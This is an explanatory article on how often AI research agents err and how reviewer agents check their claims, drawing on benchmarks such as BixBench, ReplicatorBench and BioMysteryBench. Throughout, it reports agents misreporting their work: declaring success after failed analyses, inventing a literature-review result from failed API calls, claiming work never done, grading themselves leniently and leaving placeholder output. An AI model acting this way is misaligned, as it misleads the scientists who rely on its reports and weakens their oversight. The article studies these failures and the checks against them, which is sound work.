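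Shah presented the work, already available as a preprint, at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver on 6 May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) lists "making up data" and p-hacking (running an experiment repeatedly and reporting only the best outcome) among the findings. Both descriptions are defensible, but "making up data" here means generating an undisclosed practice dataset. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously". The models involved are now old, but one lasting result may be that a model looking for these faults did far better when it could read the logs and code as well as the paper.

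### Turning a correlation into a cause

An agent can avoid all of these mistakes and still draw a causal conclusion that its data cannot support. CoDaS found that people who used social apps more at night had more symptoms of depression, with a correlation of 0.246. The apps may disturb sleep and lower mood, depressed people may lie awake and reach for their phones, or losing a job may lead to both night-time app use and depression. Any of the three would produce this correlation, so more analysis of the same two measurements cannot show which is correct.

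CoDaS checks whether each association holds after statistical adjustment for measured characteristics such as age, but it cannot adjust for anything that wasn't recorded. One of its candidate markers for insulin resistance is a person's step count divided by their resting heart rate. Arthritis can reduce step count and beta-blockers lower heart rate, so in older people the ratio may reflect illness and medication as well as fitness. Kim, Rahman and colleagues therefore treat all their candidates as hypotheses.

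Language models can supply a plausible mechanism for almost any correlation, which makes wrong conclusions harder for the reader to spot. In a smaller dataset of students, CoDaS found that longer evening phone calls went with less depression (a correlation of −0.145), and it suggested that depressed students were withdrawing socially. In the data set aside for confirmation, the correlation was +0.435. CoDaS correctly flagged the result as unstable. But its explanation had sounded sensible, and a model could just as easily have explained the opposite result as unhappy students calling their friends.

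### Declaring success after failure

Sometimes an agent reports success even though its own output shows that the analysis failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an attempt to take four research ideas from conception to publication with minimal human help, three of which failed. The paper lists "overexcitement", or declaring success despite obvious failures, among six recurring problems.

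Experts in the CoDaS study also saw this. One wrote that Biomni had "hallucinated a successful literature review outcome from failed API calls" (requests to databases). Another noted that a Biomni manuscript claimed strong biomarker candidates but also stated that they did not exist and that the tables were empty. The table lists all the problems the experts flagged.

| System | Manuscript reviews | Hallucination | Statistics | Logic | Contradicts biology | Other | Total |
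|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Data Science Agent | 21 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| AI co-scientist | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Biomni | 21 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 26 |

The pattern fits how the systems work. Data Science Agent received only one flag for hallucination, since fixed code produced its numbers, but it received many for bad statistics and bad reasoning. For example, it ranked sodium and chloride among the top biomarkers for insulin resistance, though neither is an established one. Google's AI co-scientist, which mainly generates hypotheses, received more than half of its flags for hallucination. CoDaS received one hallucination flag, for incorrect citations.

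The totals are a poor guide to which system is best. CoDaS's own developers ran the comparison, on the kind of data they had built it for. In a timed run, CoDaS worked for more than eight hours, while Biomni took about 12 minutes and Data Science Agent less than three. The experts read only the finished manuscripts, so they could not have seen an undisclosed change to the data. They flagged three problems for CoDaS but may have missed others.

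Newer models still falsely report success, although the best ones do much better. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 recent papers from physics, chemistry and computing, and asked them to write a follow-up to each. Of the 135 papers they wrote, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of its 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six agents never passed, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). The agents also judged their own work too leniently in 58 of 64 self-assessments.

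The integrity check was strict. A paper had to meet every criterion that counted, and one number that did not match the records could fail it. The judge was a language model, which *Beyond fabrication* (2026) identifies as GPT-6-Astra. That model also had the best results, so some favouritism is possible, but favouritism could not explain why four of its own 15 papers failed.

### Comparing an agent's findings with chance

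A good way to test a finding is to check how often meaningless input produces an equally strong result. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did this in *When AI Does Science* for three hypotheses about radiation and cancer from Kosmos, the system that runs long investigations on its own. They rebuilt each analysis from public data, then repeated it thousands of times with random genes in place of the ones Kosmos had chosen, a comparison called a null model.

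The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps control the reaction to DNA damage. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly certain groups of genes responded in breast cancer cells. The third was that a set of 12 genes would predict how soon prostate cancer returned after treatment.

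| Kosmos's predictor | Data | Null model | Random versions that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage response genes | 4 cell lines | 10,000 random five-gene sets | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT | 16 cell lines | 10,000 random genes | 34.1% | Not significant |
| CDO1 | 16 cell lines | 10,000 random genes | 0.39% | Supported |
| 12-gene signature | 248 patients | 5,000 random 12-gene sets | 1.66% for ranking patients, 37.4% for size of effect | Ambiguous |

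A standard test gave the 12-gene signature p = 0.007, which most readers would accept. Yet more than a third of the random signatures had an effect at least as large, perhaps because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing. The signature did better at ranking patients by risk, where it beat more than 98% of the random signatures. Even there it was only modestly useful, with a score of 0.613 where guessing would score 0.5.

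The other verdicts are less secure than they look. "Refuted" is too strong for the first hypothesis. Kosmos had no evidence for it, but the auditors had little evidence against it, because four cell lines are too few to test it. Four values can fall in 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

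The support for CDO1 depends on how Kosmos found it. If about 0.4% of genes do as well as CDO1, a genome of 20,000 genes contains around 80 of them. CDO1's result is therefore impressive if Kosmos had picked the gene in advance from the literature, but means very little if Kosmos scanned every gene in this dataset and picked one from the top, because some genes will rank near the top of any such scan. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that Kosmos drew on the literature as well as the correlations, and say that an ideal test would use new data. The audit also reports five p-values without correcting for multiple testing. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01, CDO1 still passes but the 12-gene signature's ranking result does not.

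### Looking for the analysis that would refute the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that these problems arise because agents have made analyses easy to produce. When a coding agent writes a bad program, the program soon crashes or fails its tests, and each failure rules out some wrong answers. An agent analysing a fixed dataset gets no such feedback. It can change the exclusions, the adjustments or the statistical model until a pattern appears, and every one of those choices may be defensible. Readers see the analysis that worked but not the ones that could have refuted the claim, because nobody ran or reported them.

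Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and a single planned test detects a true effect 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A positive result then raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 64%. Now suppose the agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports any that succeeds. It will almost always find support for a true hypothesis, but it will also find support for a false one 64% of the time, so a positive result raises the probability only to about 15%. The published analysis could be identical whether the agent ran one test or 20. Analyses of the same data overlap, so running 20 of them should weaken the evidence less than this calculation suggests, but would still weaken it.

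Fa and Culjak's demonstration is weaker than their argument. They gave two agents running GPT-5.2-Codex the same US health survey and asked about vitamin D and depression. One agent found that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (p = 0.0006). The other found no association (p = 0.855). But Fa and Culjak had told each agent which answer to support, which kind of method to use, and to try another analysis if the first didn't support that answer. The experiment therefore shows that agents will slant an analysis when told to, but it doesn't show that they do so when asked a neutral question.

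The two results do not conflict. For the same 10 nmol/L, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the small effect the first one found. An effect of this size would hardly matter to a patient.

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard. An agent should spend its effort trying to refute a claim, and a result should count as incomplete until it includes the best attempt to do so. Journals would ask for an analysis package that reviewers can run and could have their own agents attack. Scientists have always known they should try to refute their own claims but have seldom had the time. If an agent can produce an analysis quickly and cheaply, it can do the same for a serious attempt to refute it.

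The cost argument is persuasive, but running many tests proves little by itself. Squared glucose passed 10 checks and failed the only one that addressed the right question. An agent that is biased toward its own claim, or that fails to think of better tests, can run dozens that the claim was never likely to fail. This is a reason to have a separate agent or person do the testing.

Attacks can also reject true claims. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time, a true claim will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Requiring every claim to survive every attack would therefore reject many true claims, so the attacker, too, has to account for multiple testing. POPPER, a 2025 system that Fa and Culjak cite as a step in the right direction, combines evidence from a series of tests in a way that limits false confirmations however long the series runs, but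 it does not solve the problem of false rejections.

Data that the agent has not yet used can also narrow down the possible explanations, so Fa and Culjak go too far when they say that only experiments can. The held-out student data undermined the claim about evening calls without an experiment, and the random gene sets showed that Kosmos's evidence did not support its first hypothesis. Agents also have an advantage over human analysts because they leave a trace. A reviewer can count the tests in it and find the ones the report left out, unless the scientist ran the agent ten times and kept only one trace.

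The causal questions still require experiments, which have not become much cheaper. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the first laboratory described in Maier (2026), *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Checking was easy there because most of the experiments were on small language models, and the agents could check a result by running code. An agent that thinks it has found the gene behind SMA would have to wait months for experiments in cells or mice to show whether it is wrong.

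## How often are research agents wrong?

To measure how often an agent is wrong, someone has to find the right answer without relying on the agent's account. Experts can check a sample of what the agent wrote, or test designers can set problems whose answers they already know.

### An expert check of Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach with the system of the same name. The researchers sorted 102 statements from three of the system's reports by whether they came from a data analysis, the scientific literature, or a synthesis that interpreted the findings. Experts then judged each statement without seeing the code or papers behind it. They checked data-analysis statements by analysing the same dataset themselves, and literature statements by doing their own search. They judged syntheses only on whether they followed reasonably from the findings, which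 the experts were told to accept as correct.

The experts supported 79.4% of the statements. The published percentages imply the counts in this table.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The last column is the Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a share measured on a small sample. For an observed share p̂ in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, it runs between

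$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The study's samples are too small to show whether Kosmos's interpretations are usually right, since the true rate could be well below half or above three-quarters. The study is better evidence that the interpretations are less reliable than Kosmos's data analyses, because a gap of 28 percentage points is unlikely to be chance even in samples of this size.

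The formula assumes the statements are independent, but these came from only three reports. In one refuted statement, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. The expert found only a weak one (p of about 0.3) and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Any other statement that used those values would probably be wrong too, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

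The developer also chose the reports. Mitchener and colleagues call them representative, but at least one came from a run that the paper presents as a successful discovery. In the launch announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write that the system often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. They often run it several times on the same objective, so a scientist's first run may well be worse than the three in the study. The announcement also gives 79.4% as the accuracy of Kosmos's "conclusions", although most of the 102 statements were individual findings. The experts supported 57.9% of the syntheses, which are closer to what a reader would call conclusions.

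In one rejected synthesis, Kosmos interpreted a difference in the brain membranes of mice as an adaptation to cold. The share of polyunsaturated fats was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. The expert objected that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small shift might not affect the membrane. The radiation-biology audit found the same kind of overreach in Kosmos's hypotheses.

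Some of the refuted statements may have been right, since two competent analysts can make different choices and get different answers, and the experts could be mistaken. It is hard to say how much worse than normal 79.4% is without running the same test on reports by human scientists.

### Problems with known answers

BixBench tests agents on analyses that human bioinformaticians have already done. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes 53 scenarios with 296 questions. A language model drafted the questions from each analyst's finished work, and analysts then approved, edited or rejected them. An answer therefore counts as correct if it matches the one the original analyst reached. In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 9%.

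By 2026 the best result was 98%, but on a different set of questions. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* tested newer models on 50 questions left after curators removed or rewrote ambiguous ones. GPT-5.5 got 49 right, GPT-5.4 got 44 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 42. All three had packaged instructions for scientific tasks, but only GPT-5.5 had web access. That mattered because most of the other two models' failures came from lacking a database or other resource. Better models surely account for much of the rise from 17%, but clearer questions and better tools also contributed.

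The one GPT-5.5 answer marked wrong was arguably right. The question was about genes that cells need to survive, and more essential genes had lower scores in the data. GPT-5.5 calculated the correlations correctly from the raw scores, but the reference answer was based on the opposite sign. Benchmarks for other sciences have similar problems. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from the original code and data, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better after researchers gave it different software to work in and fixed a few grading errors, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

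The questions in BioMysteryBench are about facts that its designers hide from the agent. Examples in Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) include which gene researchers had switched off in a set of samples and which virus had infected a patient. The answers come from laboratory records or separate tests, not an analyst's judgement. Each question's author also had to show that the signal exists in the data.

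Up to five experts attempted each of the 99 questions. Of these, 76 were solved by at least one expert and 23 by none. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions experts had solved and 23.5% on the rest, or about 65% overall. The best model on the questions no expert had solved, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 30%.

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard of 5 November ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 81.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol second with 79.6%. Judging by its counts, Vals AI appears to have run 90 questions three times each, so its scores are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's. The top two models are four attempts apart out of 270. Vals AI counts a question as failed when a model's biology safety filter blocks it, so not every failure is a mistake in analysis.

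CompBioBench, a benchmark from Genentech and Roche, has 100 tasks. To make tasks with known answers, Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues generated artificial data, altered real data, and scrambled or removed labels (*Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*, 2026). For instance, if designers swap the labels on two samples, they know which two an agent should find. According to K-Dense, a company that has run the benchmark, the answers are private and an agent has to match them exactly.

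GPT-5.4 scored 83%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 82%, Claude Opus 4.6 81% and Claude Opus 4.7 78%. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order could easily be due to chance. The models differed more on the hardest questions, where Opus 4.6 scored 69%, GPT-5.4 59% and Gemini 49%. All four models now have successors, which probably do better.

Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole study. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the objective, methods and raw data of 20 published studies and asked them to produce 138 output files, such as tables of gene activity. Software compares each file with the published version. For a typical table, it multiplies the scores for matching rows, matching columns and agreement between the numbers, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.8. A table that scores 0.92 on all three fails,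 because 0.92³ is about 0.78.

The best model in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 48% of its files on the average task. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 52%, according to the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026). Scores averaged 10% for studies with more than 100 GB of raw data. A file can fail for reasons other than bad science. Claude Opus 5 lost points on three tasks because it formatted files incorrectly, and the published file might itself contain a mistake.

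### Solving a problem once or every time

An average score doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same problem. Suppose two agents both average 60%. Agent A solves the same 60% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After five attempts at each problem, A has solved 60% of them at least once and the same 60% at least four times. B has solved 99% at least once but only 34% at least four times. Reporting only the share solved at least once in five attempts would make B look nearly perfect.

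Anthropic ran each BioMysteryBench question five times, and Claude Mythos Preview analysed the results. Of the human-solvable problems that Opus 4.6 solved at all, it solved 86% at least four times out of five. Of the problems it solved that had defeated the experts, it solved only 44% that reliably and another 44% just once or twice, so it often would not have found a correct answer again. These percentages and its 23.5% average on the hard problems imply that it solved only nine of them, four reliably, so the exact split is uncertain. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern more strongly.

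A scientist with a new question doesn't know the right answer, so they can only check whether the runs agree. Disagreement is a useful warning with an agent like B, but an agent like A can repeat the same wrong answer, as GPT-5.5 mostly did in VirBench. Taking the most common answer doesn't solve this either, because it helps only if the right answer is already the most common one. Rodriques and colleagues tried a majority vote over ten runs on BixBench's multiple-choice questions and saw no improvement.

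### Reporting that a result does not hold

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already retested on new data. By criteria the teams had set in advance, 20 claims replicated and 19 did not. The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, wanted agents to have to recognise when a result fails. An agent that confirmed every claim it tested would do very well on a benchmark made only of claims that hold up, such as CORE-Bench, which contains only reproducible papers.

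The agent reads the paper and writes a plan. It then runs the analysis on the new data, usually with the human team's code, and decides whether the result meets the criteria. An agent that always answered yes would be right on 20 of the 39 claims.

| Model | Correct conclusions | Accuracy | Score for running the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 of 39 | 76.9% | 95.1% |
| o3 | 26 of 39 | 66.7% | 95.2% |
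| GPT-4o | 24 of 39 | 61.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19 of 39 | 48.7% | 69.1% |

GPT-5 can report a negative result at least some of the time, because even if it judged all 20 successful replications correctly, it must also have recognised at least 10 of the 19 failures. But with only 39 claims, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. GPT-5-mini did no better than it would have by labelling every claim as replicated. These models are old, so the scores probably understate what a current agent can do.

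The gap between the last two columns may last longer. o3 ran its analyses almost perfectly and still reached the wrong conclusion on a third of the claims. In one run that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the agent translated a script from R into Python, and the new script crashed because it had not loaded any data. The agent fixed the crash by loading a file with nearly the right name. The script then ran without errors on the wrong data, and the agent drew the wrong conclusion.

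### Why the percentages are not comparable

Kosmos's 79.4% is a share of statements, GPT-5's 76.9% is a share of replication verdicts, and Sonnet 5.5's 81.1% is a share of answers to set questions, so these similar figures are not directly comparable.

Most reports can contain errors even when most of their statements are accurate. Each discovery Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy, about five will be wrong. The chance that all 25 are right is only about 0.3% if the errors are independent, and higher if they cluster. A poor result for whole reports, like the one in *Into the Unknown*, can therefore occur even when individual statements are fairly accurate.

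Accuracy per task ignores most of what an agent writes. An agent can make a mistake and still give the right final answer, or do sound work and get no credit because it ran out of time. Benchmark designers also choose problems that are hard enough to be interesting, whereas Kosmos chooses what to write. A system could therefore raise its accuracy per statement by adding easy, true statements.

To convert one rate into another, we would need to know how many claims a report makes, how errors cluster, and which claims the main conclusion depends on. A biologist deciding whether to spend six months on a gene mostly wants to know how often the main conclusion is wrong. The 57.9% figure for Kosmos's syntheses is the closest available measure, but the experts assumed the underlying findings were correct, so it does not account for conclusions that rest on a false finding.

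### Fewer errors, but quieter ones

Newer models err less often on the same test. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Google's score rose from 60.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 76.3% with Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's from 71.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.6% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

There is also some evidence that the remaining errors are harder to notice. In the part of ReplicatorBench that uses observational data, GPT-4o's runs produced 193 runtime errors, which at least show that something went wrong, and o3's produced only 35. But o3 reached only two more correct conclusions than GPT-4o across the whole benchmark, so removing most of these visible failures improved the answers only slightly. GPT-5 had 38 runtime errors and reached six more correct conclusions than GPT-4o.

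Koch and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used GPT-5.5 to label what went wrong in each BixBench3 run. The worst runs tended to stop early or repeat a failing command, which a user would notice. Wrongly configured methods were less common in the worst runs than in other runs, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake. As agents stop crashing, we should expect more of their failures to be finished analyses with a wrong setting. However, the worst runs also more often contained made-up or placeholder output, which can be very hard to spot.

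Agents give little warning when they are wrong. Vals AI found that models gave the great majority of their wrong answers on BioMysteryBench with confidence, though OpenAI's models were somewhat more willing to leave a question open. Models from early 2025 were much more hesitant on BixBench, where they declined so many multiple-choice questions that they scored below random guessing. OpenAI reports that in case studies in scientific computing, coding agents handled well-defined requests effectively but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that the best agents completed most of its analysis pipelines, but that agents often failed to notice when the researchers had corrupted files or added decoy data.

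An agent that fails less often can still leave more hidden errors. Suppose an older agent fails on 40 of 100 analyses and 30 of those failures are crashes, while a newer one fails on 15 and three are crashes. The older agent leaves 10 wrong results that look finished, and the newer one leaves 12. The newer agent's user also has less reason to check, having seen it succeed 85 times out of 100.

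## What does a reviewer agent do, step by step?

Users have little reason to check the work of an agent that seldom fails, so several developers have built checking into the system. A separate model run checks the first agent's claims, during or after the work, and returns a list of problems. Developers call this second run a reviewer, critic, verifier or auditor, but the names don't reliably indicate what it does.

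### One claim under review

Suppose the SMA report states that gene X is up 2.3-fold in patients (p = 0.004) and cites an earlier study as consistent with this result. The reviewer first extracts the claims it can check: the size and direction of the change, the p-value, the comparison between patients and healthy controls, and the consistency with the earlier study.

The reviewer then looks in the trace for the source of each item, which is easier if the first agent left a pointer. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes an autonomous research system from Google whose writing agent tags each sentence containing a number with the log line the number came from. Without tags, the reviewer has to search, and a long trace may contain several versions of the same results table, including some the agent later replaced.

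Next, the reviewer compares the values. ScientistOne does this with ordinary code, which accepts a difference of up to 5% between the sentence and the log. The rule is crude, since it passes the report's 2.3 when the log has 2.4 but flags p = 0.004 when the log has p = 0.0044, a correct rounding that changes the value by about 9%. Gene-expression software also tends to give changes as base-2 logarithms, so the row for gene X would probably contain 1.2 (2<sup>1.2</sup> is about 2.3). A language model can make that conversion, but code that only compared the numbers would raise a false alarm. Meng and colleagues found that most of their code's flags were false alarms, including one where the code treated the "80GB" in a description of a graphics chip as an experimental result.

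A number can also match the record and still mislead. The results table probably has two p-values for each gene, one raw and one corrected for the number of tests. If the raw value is 0.004 and the corrected one is 0.2, a sentence that reports 0.004 agrees with the table, but the analysis gives little reason to think gene X is abnormal. To catch this, the reviewer has to notice which column the number came from.

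A reviewer agent needs to check whether the citation leads to the right paper and whether that paper supports the claim. The reviewer in Claude Science does both, according to Anthropic's documentation. ScientistOne has a model judge whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim. Checking only the abstract takes little compute, but it could flag a good citation if the cited paper mentions gene X only in a supplementary table.

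Finally, the reviewer returns its findings. In Claude Science, each finding shows the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant part of the transcript. The agent that made the claim must then reply by either fixing the work or arguing that the finding is mistaken. Without the second option, the agent would have to "correct" even the properly rounded p-value. But the agent can also use that option to avoid fixing a real error, so the exchange is worth reading.

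Scientists can also contest findings. Queen and colleagues describe a trial of DiscoveryAgent in which an audit agent reported a numerical error in a paper, and a participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper's number. The agent worked out that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the finding. It was right to respond to evidence this way, but a model that also gave way to insistence without evidence would be much less useful as an auditor.

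### Three jobs with one name

All these steps check whether the report matches the record. Developers also use "review" to mean judging whether a method is sound or ranking untested ideas by how plausible they seem. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A p-value can match the log even though the agent ran the wrong test, and a highly ranked idea can be false.

| Reviewer | Main job | What it reads | When it runs | Does it repeat analyses? | Who acts on its findings |
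|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Science reviewer | Matching the record | Recent responses, approved plan, saved files, execution record | After responses, during long work, on request | No | The agent under review |
| ScientistOne's Claim Verifier | Matching the record | Draft paper, logs, bibliography | Before the final paper | No | A model that rewrites the draft |
| Biomni's Scientific Review | Judging the science | The completed response | After the response, usually on request | Left to the user | The scientist |
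| PRAXIS reviewer gate | Judging the method | Plans, settings, outputs, stored rules and cases | Before results reach the report | It can order a re-run | The system itself |
| DiscoveryAgent's reviewer | Judging the research | The current round's report | At set intervals | No | The agent directing the round |
| DiscoveryAgent's audit agents | Matching the record and judging the method | The whole stored trace and code | When a scientist asks | In one of two modes | The scientist |
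| Co-Scientist's reflection agent | Assessing ideas | Hypotheses and literature | Throughout the run | There is no analysis to repeat | Other agents |

### Matching the report to the record

This job is well suited to catching the two kinds of fabrication in the SMA example, the invented reference and the quality-control step that never ran. Anthropic says its reviewer checks for both, as well as for values that contradict their source file and approved steps that the agent didn't complete.

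The reviewer can also flag some conclusions that don't follow from the method. For example, it might object if the report says that gene X causes the disease when the agent only compared patients with controls. However, it doesn't judge whether the method suited the question, and because it doesn't re-run anything, it could also miss the swapped labels.

A laboratory can narrow this gap by adding its own instructions, which apply to every review and cannot weaken the built-in checks. An instruction to compare the labels in the code with the original sample sheet might well catch the swap. Automatic review is on by default on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans but off on the cheaper Pro plan, and reviews count towards the user's allowance.

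Claude Science runs on existing Claude models, including Opus 4.8, according to Quartz (2026). The reviewer therefore probably shares some of the first agent's factual errors. Shared errors matter less for record-matching than for other kinds of review, because the reviewer can check a file or a log. The chatbots that failed to correct their own references when asked had no such record and relied only on what they had learned in training.

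ScientistOne starts checking before the paper is written. One model writes an outline and tags every factual claim with a pointer to its evidence. Ordinary code then checks that the evidence exists and that the reported score matches the best run. A second model, the Critic, looks for problems that code cannot detect, such as overclaiming, contradictions and unfair comparisons. The system then rewrites the outline to address both sets of problems, and repeats the cycle until the outline stops improving.

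The system writes the paper from this outline. Rewording can introduce new errors, so the Claim Verifier also checks the finished draft. It compares numbers with the logs from the scoring program, citations with the bibliography, and descriptions of methods with the experimental logs. It automatically flags any claim that has no source. Another model then rewrites the flagged sentences, and the draft becomes final only when no serious problems remain.

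Google's two accounts differ on what happens to claims that go beyond the evidence. In the paper, Meng and colleagues write that the system removes claims it cannot support. In *Science One Framework*, titled with the name Google now uses for the system, Meng and Pfister (2026) write that such claims are "restated conservatively rather than removed". Both may be true. The system could weaken "gene X drives the disease" to "gene X is more active in patients", but it would have to remove a claim with no evidence at all, because no weaker version would be supported either.

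The Claim Verifier has trouble with claims that contain no number. Meng and colleagues found that it could miss exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", and they suggest extending it to cover them. Many of the most important claims in biology contain no number, such as "strongly implicated" and "a promising target".

*VeriLoop* (2026) has stricter rules on rewording. The agent records each claim's wording, measure and dataset in a ledger. A claim counts as supported only after it passes seven checks run by ordinary code. One check confirms that the log file exists and is unaltered, and another forbids any change to the claim's wording after the latest evidence came in. When the system finds a problem, it blocks the report and identifies the file and line responsible.

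Suppose the agent predicted that gene X would double in activity but found a rise of only 20%. The Claim Verifier would accept "gene X rose modestly", which is accurate but omits the failed prediction. *VeriLoop* is designed to prevent that kind of rewriting. A good report would include both the prediction and the result, so the two approaches could be used together.

*VeriLoop*'s checks are less strict than they sound, though. The check against choosing results by their test scores uses only what the agent declared about its run, so a false declaration could pass this layer, although a second, independent layer also reviews the work. A user can bypass a failed check by recording a name and a written reason. The ledger doesn't prove that the agent registered a claim before seeing the results, unless someone saved an outside copy before the run.

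### Judging the method

Checking a report against the log won't catch a bad analysis that the agent reported accurately. Suppose the SMA data come from single cells, and the agent treats 5,000 cells from six people as 5,000 independent samples. Cells from the same person resemble one another, so the p-values come out much too small, yet the report still matches the log. Ma and colleagues give this kind of cell-level testing as an example of how a fluent answer can mislead.

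The PRAXIS system uses stored experience to catch mistakes. Its memory contains 156 rules and 110 negative cases, which are records of approaches that failed or do not carry over to other problems. The reviewer gate checks for missing information, settings that conflict with earlier cases, failed tools and unreliable outputs. If it finds a problem, PRAXIS makes a new plan, runs the step again or labels the result low-confidence.

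In one example, an agent planned a search for drugs that bind to EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers. Without the memory, its plan relied on a single program that predicts how molecules fit a protein. It also ignored the difference between the normal protein and a mutant version that makes tumours resistant to treatment. With the memory, the agent added a second program and stated that results for the normal protein could not be used in place of results for the mutant.

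Ma and colleagues tested the whole memory, not just the gate, on 55 planning tasks. The agent made unsafe recommendations, such as using an unsuitable method, in 32 tasks without the memory and 12 with it. The researchers scored the answers with keyword rules they had set in advance. This avoids relying on one language model to judge another, but a keyword rule can count the mention of a risk as a precaution against it.

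A stored rule can catch swapped labels if someone has thought to write it. Most people with SMA lack a working copy of SMN1, so patients should normally show less SMN1 activity than controls. If the data show the reverse, the labels are probably wrong. A gate with that rule could stop the analysis without rerunning it. For a disease with no well-known marker, the gate would need another way to detect the error.

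The memory can also cause errors. A wrong lesson from one project could affect many later ones, and overly cautious negative cases could steer the agent away from good ideas. PRAXIS has domain researchers review practice cases before it stores them, and Ma and colleagues want tighter control over what enters the memory.

Biomni's Scientific Review relies on a model's general judgement. According to Phylo's *Ask a second agent to critique a completed Biomni response*, the reviewer looks for scientific errors, misused data, missing limitations and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. In principle, this includes problems as different as an unsuitable control group and a causal claim based on a correlation. The user must request the review after the agent finishes, unless they have turned on an experimental automatic mode.

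Phylo calls the result "a critique, not a certification". For important work, it tells users to open the cited sources, inspect the data, reproduce the key calculations and have a qualified person review the conclusions. A careful scientist would have done most of this without the reviewer, but the reviewer may still save time by showing where to start. Phylo also suggests asking which of the reviewer's findings change the conclusion and which affect only the presentation.

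DiscoveryAgent separates routine criticism from detailed investigation. During a round of research, a reviewer periodically reads the report so far and comments on its novelty, rigour and direction. Another model writes the reviewer's instructions at the start of each project to suit the task, so the reviewer for a study of disease in a population might concentrate on causal claims. This reviewer works from a report, so it is unlikely to find a bug that appears only in the code.

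Audit agents can find such bugs because they have the code and the full trace. In read-only mode, they answer questions about the existing record but cannot change files or repeat the research. In the other mode, they can also write and run new code, which they keep in a separate folder to avoid confusion with the original analysis. In principle, agents in this mode can detect all four kinds of error, including swapped labels, if the original sample descriptions are available.

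Queen and colleagues give an example from a study of immune cells. DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, which are related genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" went into one family. Those letters reflect a naming system rather than ancestry. An audit agent later found the mistake, which had undermined that round's conclusion.

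The other example involved a claim that genes in a certain network position tend to be good drug targets. The team used audit agents to repeat the analysis and account for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene. The pattern weakened, and only the result for small-molecule drugs held up. Checking the report against the record could not have revealed this, because the original analysis had not included that factor.

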